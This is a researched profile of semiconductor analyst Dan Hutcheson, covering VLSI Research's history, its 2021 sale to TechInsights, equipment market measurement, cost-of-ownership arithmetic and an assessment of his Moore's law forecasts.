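# G. Dan Hutcheson: career and record as a semiconductor industry analyst

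## How did Dan Hutcheson come to lead VLSI Research and join TechInsights?

G. Dan Hutcheson is an American economist who has studied the chipmaking equipment business since about 1980. He spent most of that time at VLSI Research, a Silicon Valley market research firm that his father started and that he later ran. Since 2021 he has been vice chair of TechInsights, the Ottawa company that bought VLSI Research. He writes *The Chip Insider*, a newsletter for industry executives, and comments on the chip business in the press. Moore's law is Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip with the lowest cost per component doubles at a regular interval. Hutcheson has written about it for decades, mostly to dispute forecasts of its end.

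### The machines and their makers

A chip starts as a wafer, a thin polished disc of silicon. In a factory called a fab, the wafer goes through a long series of machines. One coats it with a light-sensitive film, and another prints the circuit pattern into that film, usually with light, in a step called lithography. Etchers then cut the pattern into the layer underneath, deposition machines add new material, and ion implanters fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The wafer repeats this cycle many times before testers identify the chips that work. Chipmakers buy these machines from specialist companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Teradyne.

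Dan's father, Jerry Hutcheson, a physicist who joined the electronics company RCA in 1959, saw chipmakers shift toward buying their equipment from outside suppliers. *SEMI Oral History Interview* is Craig Addison's December 2004 interview with him for SEMI, the trade association of the companies that supply chipmakers with equipment and materials. In the early days, Jerry said, engineers built about half of their equipment from scratch and bought the other half, most of which they had to modify. An independent equipment industry began to flourish around 1968 or 1969. Within a few years, a chipmaker could buy and maintain most machines for less than it cost to employ engineers to build them.

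The split saved money, but it also separated the people who designed the machines from the people who used them. Chipmakers would not tell a supplier what they used a machine for, how they had altered it or where it fitted in the production line. Jerry said that, to suppliers, the industry was like a black hole into which equipment vanished. One reason for the secrecy was that some suppliers were also competitors. Fairchild, for instance, made chips and also sold chip testers to other chipmakers, who disliked having a competitor's staff in their factories.

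Suppliers often designed machines without enough information, and the machines failed. Jerry estimated that a company had to sell about 20 units of a machine to break even. Most suppliers were so small that one failure could bankrupt them.

Suppliers also faced the chip cycle, the recurring rise and fall of chip sales and, more sharply, of spending on equipment. Jerry remembered growth of 20 to 30 percent on the way out of a slump and falls of 60 to 80 percent on the way into one, about every four years. He was speaking from memory, so the figures are best read as his impression of how severe the swings were. The swings drove out Eaton and General Signal, two industrial conglomerates that, by his account, bought their way into the equipment business when it was growing and left when it shrank. A supplier that had money for only one new model badly needed to know whether fabs would buy it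 and roughly how many they would buy.

### From Technical Ventures to VLSI Research

Jerry knew the problem as a buyer. RCA had once assigned him to set up an integrated-circuit laboratory and choose its equipment, so he visited the few companies that sold any. He moved to Motorola in Phoenix for about 15 months and then to Dikewood, a group of consulting scientists in Albuquerque, where he worked mainly on nuclear physics and learned how a consultancy runs. After three years there, he joined Signetics, a chipmaker in what became Silicon Valley. By the end of his time there, he was only building and adapting machines to test memory chips.

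*Evaluation of Automated Testers for LSI Production Operation* (Hutcheson, 1971), one of his surviving working papers from those years, was written for internal use. It compares the testers then on sale and recommends one from LSI Testing. He also thought a Teradyne model was a strong candidate, but worried about Teradyne's experience with the newer type of chip he had in mind. This buyer's appraisal was similar to the work he later did for suppliers.

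Jerry began forecasting at Litton, a conglomerate that wanted to sell its own tester but had no idea how big the market was. He took on the question and shocked his colleagues by predicting that the market would reach $250 million. By 2004 he put it at several billion. Litton ran short of money and closed the project, and after a brief stay at Fairchild he went to Teledyne Semiconductor to look after the equipment in three factories, in Hong Kong, India and Mountain View, California. He had to lay off many of the engineers who built machines in-house, because Teledyne could now buy the machines, and he decided that he should lay himself off too.

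In 1976, after a short spell at a testing laboratory, Jerry set up alone as a consultant under the name Technical Ventures, without much of a commercial plan. He was rising into management and did not enjoy it, the children had left home, and he and his wife thought consulting would let them travel. They did travel, but she spent the trips in hotel rooms while he worked, and she soon stayed at home. *Innovation Decisions Accelerated*, TechInsights' press release on the 2021 purchase, names Jerry and Lynda, Dan's mother, as the founders. Jerry described a one-man business to Addison and did not mention any part Lynda had in it, though both accounts could be true of a family firm.

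The firm had grown to three or four people when Dan, who was finishing an economics degree, told his father, Jerry, that he did not know what to do with his life. He did not want to work for a bank or a financial house. Jerry offered him a job, saying that physicists, chemists and engineers had all tried to make sense of the industry's ups and downs, but nobody yet understood it financially, and an economist might help.

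They incorporated because a consultancy that lived from one assignment to the next might not last long enough for Dan to make a career there. They could not use the name Technical Ventures, because General Electric and a business in Los Angeles already did, and they had about eight hours to find another. They chose VLSI Research, though they weren't sure they liked it. VLSI stands for very-large-scale integration, which means putting large numbers of transistors on one chip. The firm has no connection with VLSI Technology, a chipmaker with a similar name.

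The firm's services were also changing. Jerry had meant to help suppliers design machines, but clients were more anxious to know whether a machine would sell, so he moved into marketing and economics. His biggest client was Eaton, which was buying up equipment companies, and all his work for it was private to Eaton. One day, after visiting Eaton's ion implanter division, he and Ralph Miller were stuck for several hours in the Austin airport. Miller told him that the private studies were fine, but that what they really needed was a continuing one that kept them up to date. Miller or someone else (Jerry was no longer certain) had already proposed the idea to Dataquest, the established electronics research firm, which had refused because the equipment industry was too small.

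Jerry took it on. Giving up the consulting left the firm short of money for a while, and the new product did not exist yet. To have something to show, the staff outlined everything they planned to cover and made four notebooks with hand-lettered covers. When visitors came from Tektronix, which then made chip-testing equipment, the hosts proudly laid the notebooks out on the conference table. The visitors asked what was in them, but the notebooks were empty. Tektronix did not get in touch again for about four years.

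Jerry thought Teradyne was the first customer to subscribe, and he admitted that the contents were still "mostly promise and not much substance" at that point. The volumes on test equipment came easily because he had spent years working on testers, but those on wafer processing were much harder. He said he thought his firm was the first to set out to research the equipment industry as a whole, though he named several consultants who were at work before him, most of them on lithography alone. He was a founder recalling events more than 20 years old, and there is no rival's account to compare with his. The story about the notebooks is easier to trust because it doesn't flatter him.

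### Dan's years at the firm

Jerry founded VLSI Research, and Dan joined when it was already running, though some profiles call Dan the founder. Long before the sale, Pountain (1996), in *Idealog 18*, a column for the British magazine *PC Pro*, introduced Jerry as the company's founder and Dan as his son and co-author.

Dan probably joined the firm between 1978 and 1980. Jerry did not give the year, but he recalled that in about 1978, when he was working for Eaton, the firm did not yet have its present name, and he linked the change of name to Dan's arrival. The Chip History Center's *Historical Perspectives* (1999), a slide, quotes a 1980 report by Jerry and Dan, *The VLSI Capital Equipment Outlook*.

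In the line on the slide, father and son wrote that electron-beam lithography, which draws the pattern with a beam of electrons instead of printing it with light, would not pay until a machine could process 20 wafers an hour. They were asking how fast the machine had to run before a fab could afford it, rather than whether it worked. The cost-of-ownership model Dan later took credit for grew out of the same sort of question. By 1984 he was speaking under his own name at ISS, an industry conference, where he joked that X-ray lithography was always just around the corner of a building with four corners.

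There is also no published date for when he became chief executive. SEMI's *G. Dan Hutcheson*, a 2019 speaker biography, lists him as chairman and CEO. Computer History Museum's undated *G. Dan Hutcheson* lists him as CEO and credits him with more than 30 years in the field, so it is very unlikely to predate about 2010. Jerry stopped going regularly to ISS around 1991 or 1992, and by late 2004 he had missed the last three or four of SEMI's annual West Coast trade shows. That would fit a gradual handover during the 1990s, but it would also fit other explanations.

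The biographies agree that Hutcheson holds a master's degree in economics from San Jose State University. The Computer History Museum adds that he took some engineering courses at the University of California, Berkeley. None of them gives a year, so it is unclear whether he was finishing the master's when he went to his father for advice or earned it later. Such biographies are usually based on text the speaker supplies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

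### The sale to TechInsights

TechInsights takes chips and devices apart and sells reports on what it finds. The business began in the 1980s, when MOSAID, an Ottawa company, started dissecting memory chips and diagramming their circuits. According to Ottawa Business Journal's *Intelligent move*, MOSAID spun the work off in 1989 as Semiconductor Insights, which later took the name TechInsights and in 2016 merged with Chipworks, another Ottawa firm that did the same work. By 2021 it had about 400 employees, half of them in the Ottawa area. Its engineers dismantled products such as phones and the laser sensors from self-driving cars to identify each part and work out how it functioned and what it cost. Chipmakers bought the results to see what their competitors were doing, and law firms and government agencies bought them too.

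Teardowns describe existing products, but customers were increasingly asking what would come next in both the technology and the market. They wanted a "crystal ball", the chief technology officer, Jason Abt, told the Ottawa Business Journal. The chief executive, Gavin Carter, said in the press release that he had been looking for a partner able to "reverse engineer the future". Hutcheson's own reason was that nobody had yet combined market and technical analysis on one platform.

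TechInsights' business model probably mattered too. A fund run by the private equity firm Oakley Capital had been its majority owner since May 2017. Oakley Capital's *TechInsights* describes how the company moved under that ownership from selling one-off projects to selling subscriptions, a change Jerry Hutcheson had made at VLSI Research some 40 years earlier. A company that sells subscriptions to its content has good reason to acquire more of it, and VLSI Research came with a long run of data and clients who were used to paying by subscription.

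TechInsights announced its purchase of VLSI Research on Wednesday 18 August 2021. The Ottawa Business Journal reported that the deal had closed that Monday. The parties did not disclose the price. Some accounts incorrectly date the purchase to 2020.

Four months later, in December 2021, the Oakley fund agreed to sell its stake in TechInsights. A newer Oakley fund took the majority alongside CVC Growth Funds when the sale closed in March 2022. CVC's *Oakley agrees sale of TechInsights and follow on investment* (2021) put the older fund's gross return at about 18.8 times its investment. Neither investor has published how much, if anything, VLSI Research added to that return.

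### After the purchase

From 20 April 2022 TechInsights redirected visitors from the VLSI Research website to its own, gave subscribers new log-ins and renamed the product line Manufacturing Analysis. The Chip History Center, an online museum that Hutcheson thought up and that drew on the library his father had begun, now describes itself as originally a TechInsights project, although it opened in September 2004, almost 17 years before TechInsights bought VLSI Research.

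VLSI Research was the first of several market-analysis firms that TechInsights acquired. It then bought the Linley Group and the McClean Report. In June 2022 it added Strategy Analytics, a Boston firm that covered wireless and automotive electronics (CVC, *TechInsights acquires Strategy Analytics*, 2022). That December it bought IC Knowledge, whose software estimates what a chip costs to make, and counted it as its fifth market-analysis firm in less than two years (TechInsights, 2022). By then TechInsights had more than 500 employees and Abt was looking for more companies to buy, according to Ottawa Business Journal's *TechInsights lands fifth acquisition in two years amid surging demand*. TechInsights has since acquired TECHCET, a consultancy on chipmaking materials, according to its *Semiconductor Materials Intelligence*, which doesn't give the date of the purchase.

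When TechInsights bought VLSI Research, Hutcheson stepped down as chief executive and became vice chair of TechInsights. He had that title by December 2021, when it appeared in a conference biography from AVS (2021), a scientific society. In early 2026, TechInsights' *G. Dan Hutcheson* listed him as "Vice Chair, Senior Research Fellow", and in August 2026 its *Dan Hutcheson* still listed him as vice chair, under the heading Manufacturing Analysis. TechInsights does not spell out his duties, but "Senior Research Fellow" suggests research and advice. The product line that used to be VLSI Research has its own director, Boris Metodiev. In *Semiconductor Market Outlook*, Metodiev (2026) presented its forecasts at an industry workshop in June 2026, including an increase in the predicted growth of equipment sales for the year from 24 to 27 percent.

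## How does he measure the chipmaking equipment market?

VLSI Research sold its clients databases of equipment sales. Whether a new machine is worth its price to a fab depends on its cost of ownership, which is the full cost of buying and running it over its life, divided by the number of good wafers it processes.

### Counting the machines

Jerry Hutcheson developed the databases that later became Dan's work. SEMI gave Jerry its sales and marketing award in 2002 for developing relational databases that "could be consistently maintained and provide a valid history", according to TechInsights' *Jerry Hutcheson and his 2002 award for Sales and Marketing*. A relational database keeps records in linked tables, so an analyst can total the same sales by supplier, type of machine or year. The categories need to stay consistent from year to year, even as suppliers merge and product lines change.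 Otherwise, a jump in sales of etchers may only reflect a change in what counts as an etcher.

Jerry told Addison that many early market reports were mostly opinion, with little research behind them. He said he had adapted the methods he knew from the laboratory to markets, but he did not explain how the firm collected its sales figures. A publicly traded supplier publishes its total revenue, but often not its revenue from each type of machine, so an analyst has to ask around or estimate the split. A reader can't tell from a finished table which numbers came from suppliers and which were estimates.

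TechInsights still sells the data. Its *Solid CSUB Rebound* (2025) describes a database of quarterly and annual figures for lithography, ion implantation, deposition, etching and cleaning, polishing and inspection, with smaller categories under each.

Outsiders relied on the firm's numbers too. Microprocessor Report (1993), a trade newsletter, cited VLSI Research on equipment depreciation when it estimated what a microprocessor costs to make. *Cost of Ownership Model for the Laser Memory Yield Enhancement System* (Coskun, Hacihabiboglu and colleagues, 1997), a student project at Portland State University, used VLSI Research's figures for machine prices. Those figures show prices rising 13 percent a year between 1982 and 1992, enough to more than triple them over the ten years.

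### Rankings and surveys

VLSI Research also ranked suppliers each year by revenue in dollars. This included revenue from machines for making chips and a few related products, such as disk drive heads, and from service, support and refurbished machines. It excluded machines for making flat-panel displays. Because service counted, a supplier with thousands of old machines in use got credit for maintaining them. A stronger yen also lifts Japanese suppliers in a dollar ranking, even if they sell no more.

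The firm ranked ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, first for 2011 with $7.9 billion, ahead of Applied Materials with $7.4 billion and Tokyo Electron with $6.2 billion. The newest annual figures, in TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, put the whole market at $136.2 billion, up 13 percent. ASML led again with $27.5 billion, about a fifth of the total, followed by Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA.

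The total is close to a separate count by SEMI. *Global semiconductor equipment sales set to hit record US$165.9B in 2026* (Hess, 2026) reports SEMI's forecast that sales will rise 23.2 percent to $165.9 billion in 2026. That implies about $134.7 billion for 2025, roughly 1 percent below TechInsights' figure.

The order of the suppliers is less settled. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) gives a ranking by Global Net, a Japanese research firm, with the same four companies at the top but China's Naura in fifth place, where TechInsights has KLA. Global Net and TechInsights may define equipment differently. KLA specialises in inspection machines, and Global Net may not count them, though this is only a guess.

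The firm surveyed customers because revenue doesn't show whether they are happy. In 1994 it rated Novellus, which made deposition machines, the best semiconductor equipment company in the world, according to SEMI's *About Bob Graham*, a tribute to the man who then ran Novellus. TechInsights has continued the survey. The 2025 edition ran for two and a half months in five languages and collected 2,034 forms with 28,476 answers, according to Semiconductor Digest's *TechInsights announces 2025 global semiconductor supplier award winners*. Advantest ranked first among large suppliers, and FormFactor ranked first among the rest.

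The number of forms returned is of little use without the number sent out, because satisfied or angry customers may be more likely to reply. When SEMI gave Dan the same award as his father, SEMI (2012) said that most of the industry's leading firms relied on his research services and databases, so some of the suppliers in the survey are probably paying clients of the company that grades them. There's no evidence that this has biased the results, but a supplier's award would be more convincing if the response rate were published.

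### What a machine costs to own

The price of a machine is a poor guide to what it costs a fab, because an expensive machine may process so many more wafers that each one costs less. Cost of ownership puts price and output into one figure. Jimenez, in *Cost of ownership and overall equipment efficiency*, gives the standard formula, which in words is:

cost per good wafer = (purchase cost + running cost + cost of wafers spoiled) / (life × throughput × utilisation × yield)

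Throughput is the number of wafers the machine handles in an hour. Utilisation is the share of all hours in which it is producing, and yield is the share of wafers that come out good. Multiplying these three by the machine's life in hours gives the total number of good wafers it will make.

Two hypothetical machines each last five years, run 80 percent of the time, cost $1 million a year to operate and have a yield of 98 percent. The cheaper one costs $10 million and processes 100 wafers an hour. Over five years, it runs for 35,040 of 43,800 hours and processes about 3.5 million wafers, of which 3.43 million are good. Excluding the cost of spoiled wafers, the fab spends $15 million ($10 million on the machine and $5 million on operating it), or about $4.37 per good wafer.

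The other machine costs $20 million and handles 220 wafers an hour. The fab spends $25 million over the five years and gets 7.55 million good wafers, at about $3.31 each. This machine is cheaper to own despite its higher purchase price, and would be at any speed above about 167 wafers an hour.

This holds only if the fab needs the extra wafers. If it can use no more than the 3.43 million the cheaper machine would make, the more expensive one sits idle much of the time. With the same running cost, it then costs $7.28 per good wafer, and a salesman who quotes $3.31 is assuming a full factory.

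Spoiled wafers can cost more than everything else combined. If a fab has already spent $500 on each wafer before it reaches the machine, a yield of 98 percent means losing two wafers for every 98 good ones, which adds about $10.20 to the cost of each good wafer on either machine. Raising the yield to 99 percent would save about $5.15 per good wafer, more than the cost per wafer of owning either machine.

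Jimenez found something similar when he compared two furnaces for making solar cells. A $1.2 million conveyor furnace cost 4 cents per good wafer and a $1.3 million batch furnace cost 16 cents, mostly because the conveyor furnace was cheaper to run. A 3 percent increase in the share of wafers it spoiled would have eliminated the advantage. His company sells the software that calculated these costs, though the importance of yield follows from the formula.

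Buyer and seller can still get different answers from the same formula if they define its terms differently. One might count an hour spent cleaning the machine as production, and the other as downtime. SEMI publishes two voluntary standards that define these terms. *Management accounting and R&D cooperation*, by Wouters and Sandholzer, describes how E10 sorts a machine's time into six states, including production, standby and unscheduled downtime, while E35 defines the costs. E35 lists 20 elements of the cost of owning the equipment and three of the cost of spoiled wafers. It also supplies default values, such as the cost of floor space, for users who lack their own. Chipmakers could put their private figures into a calculation that several companies had developed together. SEMI still sells E35, now in revision E35-1022.

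### Who built the first model?

TechInsights' biography of Hutcheson credits him with developing "the first factory cost-of-ownership models" in the early 1980s. Accounts from outside the firm differ. Jimenez wrote that such models began in the chip industry at Intel in the mid-1980s, when Intel wanted a better way to choose equipment. An Intel employee on assignment then took the idea to SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers. Coskun and colleagues identified the employee as Dean Toombs and dated the start of SEMATECH's own model to 1990. According to Jimenez, the early versions were awkward to use, but they improved and the industry adopted them, and SEMI's standard came later.

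VLSI Research has no part in either account. The students used the firm's price data but did not connect the firm with the model. Wouters and Sandholzer, who consulted 17 specialists on the standards, traced the basic equation to a 1991 paper by Carnes and Su and a later one that Jimenez co-wrote. Jimenez is not a neutral historian either, because SEMATECH hired his company in 1994 to support and improve its software.

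Hutcheson could still have been earlier, since the 1980 forecast about electron-beam lithography already depended on wafers per hour. "Factory" may also mean a model of a whole fab, whereas Jimenez noted that cost of ownership, as the standard defines it, covers single process steps. The claim is plausible as a statement about work inside VLSI Research. Showing that the model was the first of its kind anywhere would require a dated copy. The method the industry adopted seems to have come from Intel through SEMATECH.

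A related claim, that he built the first factory cost-optimisation model in 1984, has less support. TechInsights does not mention it in a biography that credits him with other firsts, and SEMI left it out when it honoured him in 2012. The Computer History Museum says only that he developed many industry models. By September 1983 a competitor, Dataquest (1983), had a section called "Manufacturing Cost Analysis" in its semiconductor service, along with market estimates for one kind of equipment. A heading in a table of contents doesn't prove that Dataquest had a factory model, but the subject was not new in 1984.

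In his 1996 column, Pountain credited Jerry with inventing the return-on-investment model that all the big chip companies used to guide their investment plans. This may not be the cost-of-ownership model, since return on investment compares the profit from a project with the money put into it. Pountain gave no source for the claim, which he made while praising an article by both Hutchesons. Still, he was writing while father and son were publishing together, and he named the father as the inventor. The modelling was probably a joint effort, at least in the early years.

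### Why equipment sales swing so hard

A fab buys machines mainly to make more chips than it made last year, so equipment sales depend on how fast demand for chips is growing as well as on how large it is. Suppose a chipmaker has 100 machines and has to replace a tenth of them every year. If demand rises by 20 percent, it orders 30 machines, 20 to expand and 10 to replace worn-out ones. If demand stays level the next year, it needs only 12 replacements for its 120 machines, so its equipment orders fall by 60 percent even though it sells as many chips as before.

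If demand falls, a chipmaker can also put off replacing equipment. The years needed to plan and build fabs make the swings in orders worse. Chipmakers tend to order at the same time, when chips are scarce. Their new capacity then arrives together, which pushes down chip prices and gives them all a reason to stop buying.

VLSI Research's rankings list equipment revenue for Applied Materials of $8.5 billion in 2007, $5.9 billion in 2008 and $3.6 billion in 2009, a drop of 58 percent in two years. ASML's revenue fell by 56 percent over the same period, then more than tripled by 2011. Both falls were slightly less than the 60 to 80 percent that Jerry remembered.

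The pattern does not hold every year. In 2025, revenue at the 50 largest chip suppliers grew 28 percent, according to TechInsights' *Top Suppliers of Q1 2026 and Top-50 Semiconductor Suppliers of 2025*, while equipment sales grew only 13 percent. The revenue growth came mainly from processors and memory for AI. Higher chip prices can raise revenue without a matching rise in the number of wafers, and fabs need time to add machines. TechInsights and SEMI both forecast faster growth in equipment sales for 2026, which is consistent with such a delay.

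Hutcheson advised looking at data more often to spot a turn in the cycle. Most people mistakenly use monthly or quarterly figures, he told Solid State Technology (2012) at an industry conference that June. With so few points, they can't tell a trend from an oddity until it is too late to act. He preferred weekly data and read several series together, including factory capacity, chip prices and inventories. An analyst also has to know which series move ahead of the cycle and which move with it.

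### How his forecasts turned out

Hutcheson is said to have been the first to forecast a recession in the chip industry. Neither TechInsights nor SEMI repeats this in its account of his career, and there is no dated forecast to compare with what followed, so the claim has no real support. By Jerry's account, slumps came every three or four years, so predicting another took skill only if the forecast included its timing.

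TechInsights also says that his models "accurately predict trends" and lists several, including the move of memory-chip production from the United States to Japan and later to Korea. It does not say when he made each prediction, and it lists no failures. His record is more mixed on the few forecasts that have dates.

Later events supported both the 1980 warning about electron-beam lithography and the 1984 joke about X-rays. Wouters and Sandholzer, drawing on earlier research, describe both technologies as still only candidates to replace light in the 1990s. In the following decade, immersion lithography, which prints through liquid, extended the use of light. However, the electron-beam forecast was conditional and had no deadline, so it was hard to get wrong.

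Another item on TechInsights' list is the rise of fabless companies, which design chips and pay other firms to make them. VLSI Research (1997) was more skeptical. The firm reasoned that owning a fab must have some advantage, because otherwise giant fabless companies would exist and at least one of the industry's giants would have given up its fabs. AMD gave up its fabs in 2009, and Nvidia became a giant without ever owning one. Hutcheson may have predicted this shift in other work, but in 1997 his firm was explaining why it hadn't happened.

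In the June 2012 interview he said chips seemed to have already passed the bottom of the cycle. He expected prices to strengthen in the second half of the year, provided Europe's economy did not get worse, and said many chipmakers were raising their equipment budgets for that reason. Any such increase did not last. Nine of the ten largest equipment suppliers on a 2013 list by Gartner, a rival research firm, had lower revenue than VLSI Research had recorded for them in 2011. The exception was Lam, which had bought Novellus in between. Gartner may have counted more narrowly, which would exaggerate the fall. The comparison also doesn't show whether he was right about chip sales, which can recover well before equipment spending does.

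## What did he argue about Moore's law, and was he right?

Hutcheson argued that forecasts of Moore's law based on physics alone have failed because engineers keep finding ways around physical barriers. He expected the law to end for an economic reason, when the next improvement costs more than it is worth. In 2005 he thought it virtually certain that the end would come sometime this century. He faulted pessimists for reasoning only from what they already knew, which did not allow for invention, and optimists for extrapolating in a straight line.

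In public, Hutcheson has mostly been optimistic about Moore's law. His keynote *Moore's Law* (2003) dismissed reports during a bad slump that the law was dead. He listed eleven causes of the slump, including the dot-com bubble, a saturated phone market and the attacks of 11 September 2001, but not a failure of Moore's law. He wrote *The First Nanochips* (2004) for Scientific American partly as a tribute to the engineers who kept refining the same basic way of making chips. He complained that they got little recognition, calling them the Rodney Dangerfields of nanotechnology, after the comedian who got no respect.

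### How far costs can rise

Moore's law requires each transistor to get cheaper, but the wafer can still get more expensive, and Hutcheson calculated by how much. If each node, or generation of manufacturing technology, doubles the number of functions on a wafer, and the cost per function has to fall by 30 percent, the new wafer can cost 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times as much as the old one. For example, a $1,000 wafer with 100 functions costs $10 per function, while a $1,400 wafer with 200 functions costs $7 per function.

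Because the allowance compounds, a wafer could cost almost 29 times as much after ten nodes as at the start, while each function would cost less than 3 percent of its starting cost.

All of this assumes that the number of functions doubles at each node. If a node provides only 1.5 times as many functions, the wafer can cost just 5 percent more, and at about 1.43 times it can't cost any more at all. A chipmaker can therefore reach the economic limit without a jump in costs, because shrinking has become harder. The 30 percent fall in cost per function is also a choice. If that cost only had to stay level, the wafer could double in cost at every node, but the main benefit of Moore's law would be gone.

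Fab costs seemed to break the rule. Hutcheson calculated that they had risen 1.7 times for every doubling of transistors between 1977 and 1987. By his account Hartwig Ruell, a Siemens executive, named the trend Hutcheson's Law. Others call it Rock's Law or Moore's second law. (He has dated the name to 1989 and his own chart to 1990, so at least one of the dates is off.)

But a newer fab also makes far more transistors. In the tables for Hutcheson's *Moore's Law and the race to the bottom* (2006), an average fab cost $9 million in 1977 and $300 million in 1988, or 33 times as much. The 1988 fab started twice as many wafers a month, and each was 150 millimetres across instead of 102, so the fab processed about 4.3 times as much silicon. His keynote tables show 22 times as many transistors on an average square centimetre. A chipmaker therefore got about 96 times as many transistors for 33 times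 the money, and the fab cost per transistor fell by about two-thirds. His conclusion that fab costs "are not a threat" was fair for those years.

Lithography is a more extreme case. The first tool on his list is a camel-hair brush that cost 10 cents in 1957. A new machine cost over $100,000 in 1974, just over $1 million in 1990 and over $20 million in 2004. The 200-fold rise after 1974 is about 42 percent every two years, close to what the rule allows for the whole wafer. But the machines also got faster, from 30 wafers an hour in 1974 to 125 in 2003, and the wafers grew from about 75 millimetres across to 300. The price of a machine per unit of silicon area it could print in an hour therefore only about tripled in 30 years, while the number of transistors on each square centimetre rose about ten-thousandfold. Chips now need more rounds of printing, but this cancels only a small part of the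 gain.

### What the 1996 article predicted

Jerry and Dan Hutcheson published *Technology and Economics in the Semiconductor Industry* in Scientific American in 1996. The magazine warned in the subtitle that the days of runaway growth "may be numbered" and asked on its cover whether the end of microchip progress was in sight.

The Hutchesons argued that costs climb steeply as a manufacturing technology nears its limits, so buyers may refuse the price well before engineers reach the physical limit, according to passages quoted in Byte's *The Limits of Computing* (1998). They cited the history of other industries. Aircraft improved exponentially from 1903 to about 1970, when the Boeing 747 set the standard for size and Concorde for speed. Larger and faster planes were possible but would not have been profitable. Manufacturers turned to fuel efficiency, comfort and planes for particular routes,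 and people kept flying. The Hutchesons expected chipmakers to diversify in the same way.

Hutcheson later made the same point with cars. The Ford records he used for his 2003 keynote show that the average cost of making a car fell from $394 in 1904 to $205 in 1918, then rose to $343 by 1922. He took 1918 as the point where the assembly line could not cut costs any further. Inflation after the First World War accounts for some of the rise, so the turning point is less clear than he made it sound, but he was right that people went on buying cars.

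Readers in 1996 took the article as a warning. Pountain thought the Hutchesons had made a convincing case that chips might soon stop getting cheaper and that the industry "may have to grow up". In *The End of Moore's Law*, the reviewer for CUUG, a Canadian computer users' group, drew the more definite conclusion that the cost of a fab was doubling every three years and that by the early 2000s it might take a consortium of all the industry's giants to build one.

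Around 2017 Hutcheson gave a quite different account of the article in Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*. He recalled that Scientific American had asked him and his father to argue that the law would continue, and added, "Clearly we got it right." A 2021 biography from AVS likewise counts his Scientific American articles among his answers to the "doomsayers".

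Both readings have support in the text. The Hutchesons wrote that none of the industry's past problems had turned out to be "the dreaded showstopper", and that chipmaking was unlikely to stop abruptly any time soon. But they also explained how the growth would end. Once the cost per bit began to rise permanently, they expected a change that "significantly alters business models". They set no date for this, and in 2017 Hutcheson noted that it still hadn't happened. His later account keeps the reassurance and plays down the warning. The warning was the more original of the two, but it wasn't wholly new. Gordon Moore had told the American Physical Society in March 1993 that the industry was running into economic limits, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Chip Advances Surge Ahead*.

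Hutcheson's dated forecast, the shared factory, did not come true on time. If fab costs had doubled every three years from the $1.2 billion in his table for 1994, an average fab would have cost $9.6 billion by 2003. Instead, his figures stay between about $1.2 billion and $1.4 billion for the rest of the 1990s, and his forecast for 2003 was $2.5 billion. Some fabs cost more than the average. The Los Angeles Times' *Quantum Leaps* put the price of AMD's Dresden plant, due to open in 1999, at $1.9 billion, but one company could still pay for it. Hutcheson later said that his firm had predicted the levelling-off in the early 1990s, which is hard to reconcile with a 1996 article that left its readers expecting costs to keep doubling.

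### Thirty-eight to nothing

In the same piece for Chip History, Hutcheson gave his personal record on Moore's law as "38:0". He did not list the 38 cases. Checking the score would require the name and date of each forecast he opposed, its author's definition of the end of Moore's law, its deadline, and proof that Hutcheson disagreed before the deadline passed. By 2017 he had been in the business for about 38 years, so the score may count years instead of forecasts, though this is only a guess. If it does, the score would be weak evidence, because most of the wins would come from repeating the same bet.

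A slowdown is the awkward case. Hutcheson's own figures for 2003 show that the time chips took to double in complexity was anything but steady:

| Period | Average months to double |
|---|---|
| 1959–1965 | 12 |
| 1966–1975 | 17 |
| 1976–1985 | 22 |
| 1986–1995 | 32 |
| 1996–2001 | 22 |

A prediction in 1985 that progress was about to slow would have been right for a decade, but a prediction that it would stop would have been wrong. A score of 38 to nothing is believable if it counts only predictions that progress would stop, and much less believable if it also counts predictions that it would slow.

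### Memory worth a hundred times the world economy

In 2005 Hutcheson claimed that the DRAM (the chips used as a computer's working memory) sold in 2000 would have been worth $5,328.9 trillion after adjusting for inflation, which he put at just over a hundred times world output. Actual sales were about $28.9 billion.

The table behind the claim is in his 2003 keynote. In 1971 suppliers sold a million memory chips of 1,024 bits each for $13 million, or about 1.27 cents a bit. He multiplied that price by all the bits sold in each later year, which gives $3,275 trillion for 2000. The figure of roughly $5,328 trillion is in the row for 2001, so he probably copied the wrong line.

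Using the right line would not make the claim any more sensible. At 1971 prices, a 128-megabit chip would have cost about $1.7 million. The average memory chip in 2000 sold for a little over $7, and people bought four billion of them because they were cheap. At the old price they would have bought hardly any. The calculation applies 1971 memory prices to the far larger quantity sold in 2000, whereas an inflation adjustment corrects for the change in prices generally.

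He added that national accounts had never captured the effect. But American statisticians had been adjusting computer prices for better quality since the mid-1980s. In 1996 they also stopped valuing output at the prices of a single fixed year, partly because old computer prices made growth look too fast. Even without the trillions, his table shows a remarkable fall in the price of a bit of memory, more than 100,000-fold in 29 years.

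### His calls on lithography

In 1980 the Hutchesons wanted electron-beam machines to process 20 wafers an hour, which was slow compared with optical machines. Hutcheson's later table lists optical machines at 120 wafers an hour in 1979 and 60 in 1982, so he and his father were willing to accept a machine three to six times slower, presumably because it could draw finer patterns. Electron beams came into regular use for drawing masks, the stencils from which other machines print, but fabs did not adopt them for mass production. Fourteen years after Hutcheson joked about X-rays, Byte reported that nobody had yet used them to make a commercial chip.

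Hutcheson made his most detailed predictions in about 1997, in *Ten trends shaping the next 10 years*, where he called light the "safe bet" for lithography. He was right, though most of the industry's money was already going into it. He was less accurate about which wavelength chipmakers would use, because this time he underestimated what engineers could do. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns, and he expected 193-nanometre light to work for features down to about 130 nanometres, possibly 100, after which 157 or 126 nanometres would probably take over. Chipmakers instead used 193-nanometre light for 90-nanometre features in 2003 and 65-nanometre features in 2005, and neither of the shorter wavelengths ever reached mass production.

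He also suggested that the choice of lithography might matter less after that, because the wiring between transistors would limit a chip's speed. It has mattered a great deal, and ASML leads other equipment suppliers because of its lithography machines, including the only ones that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

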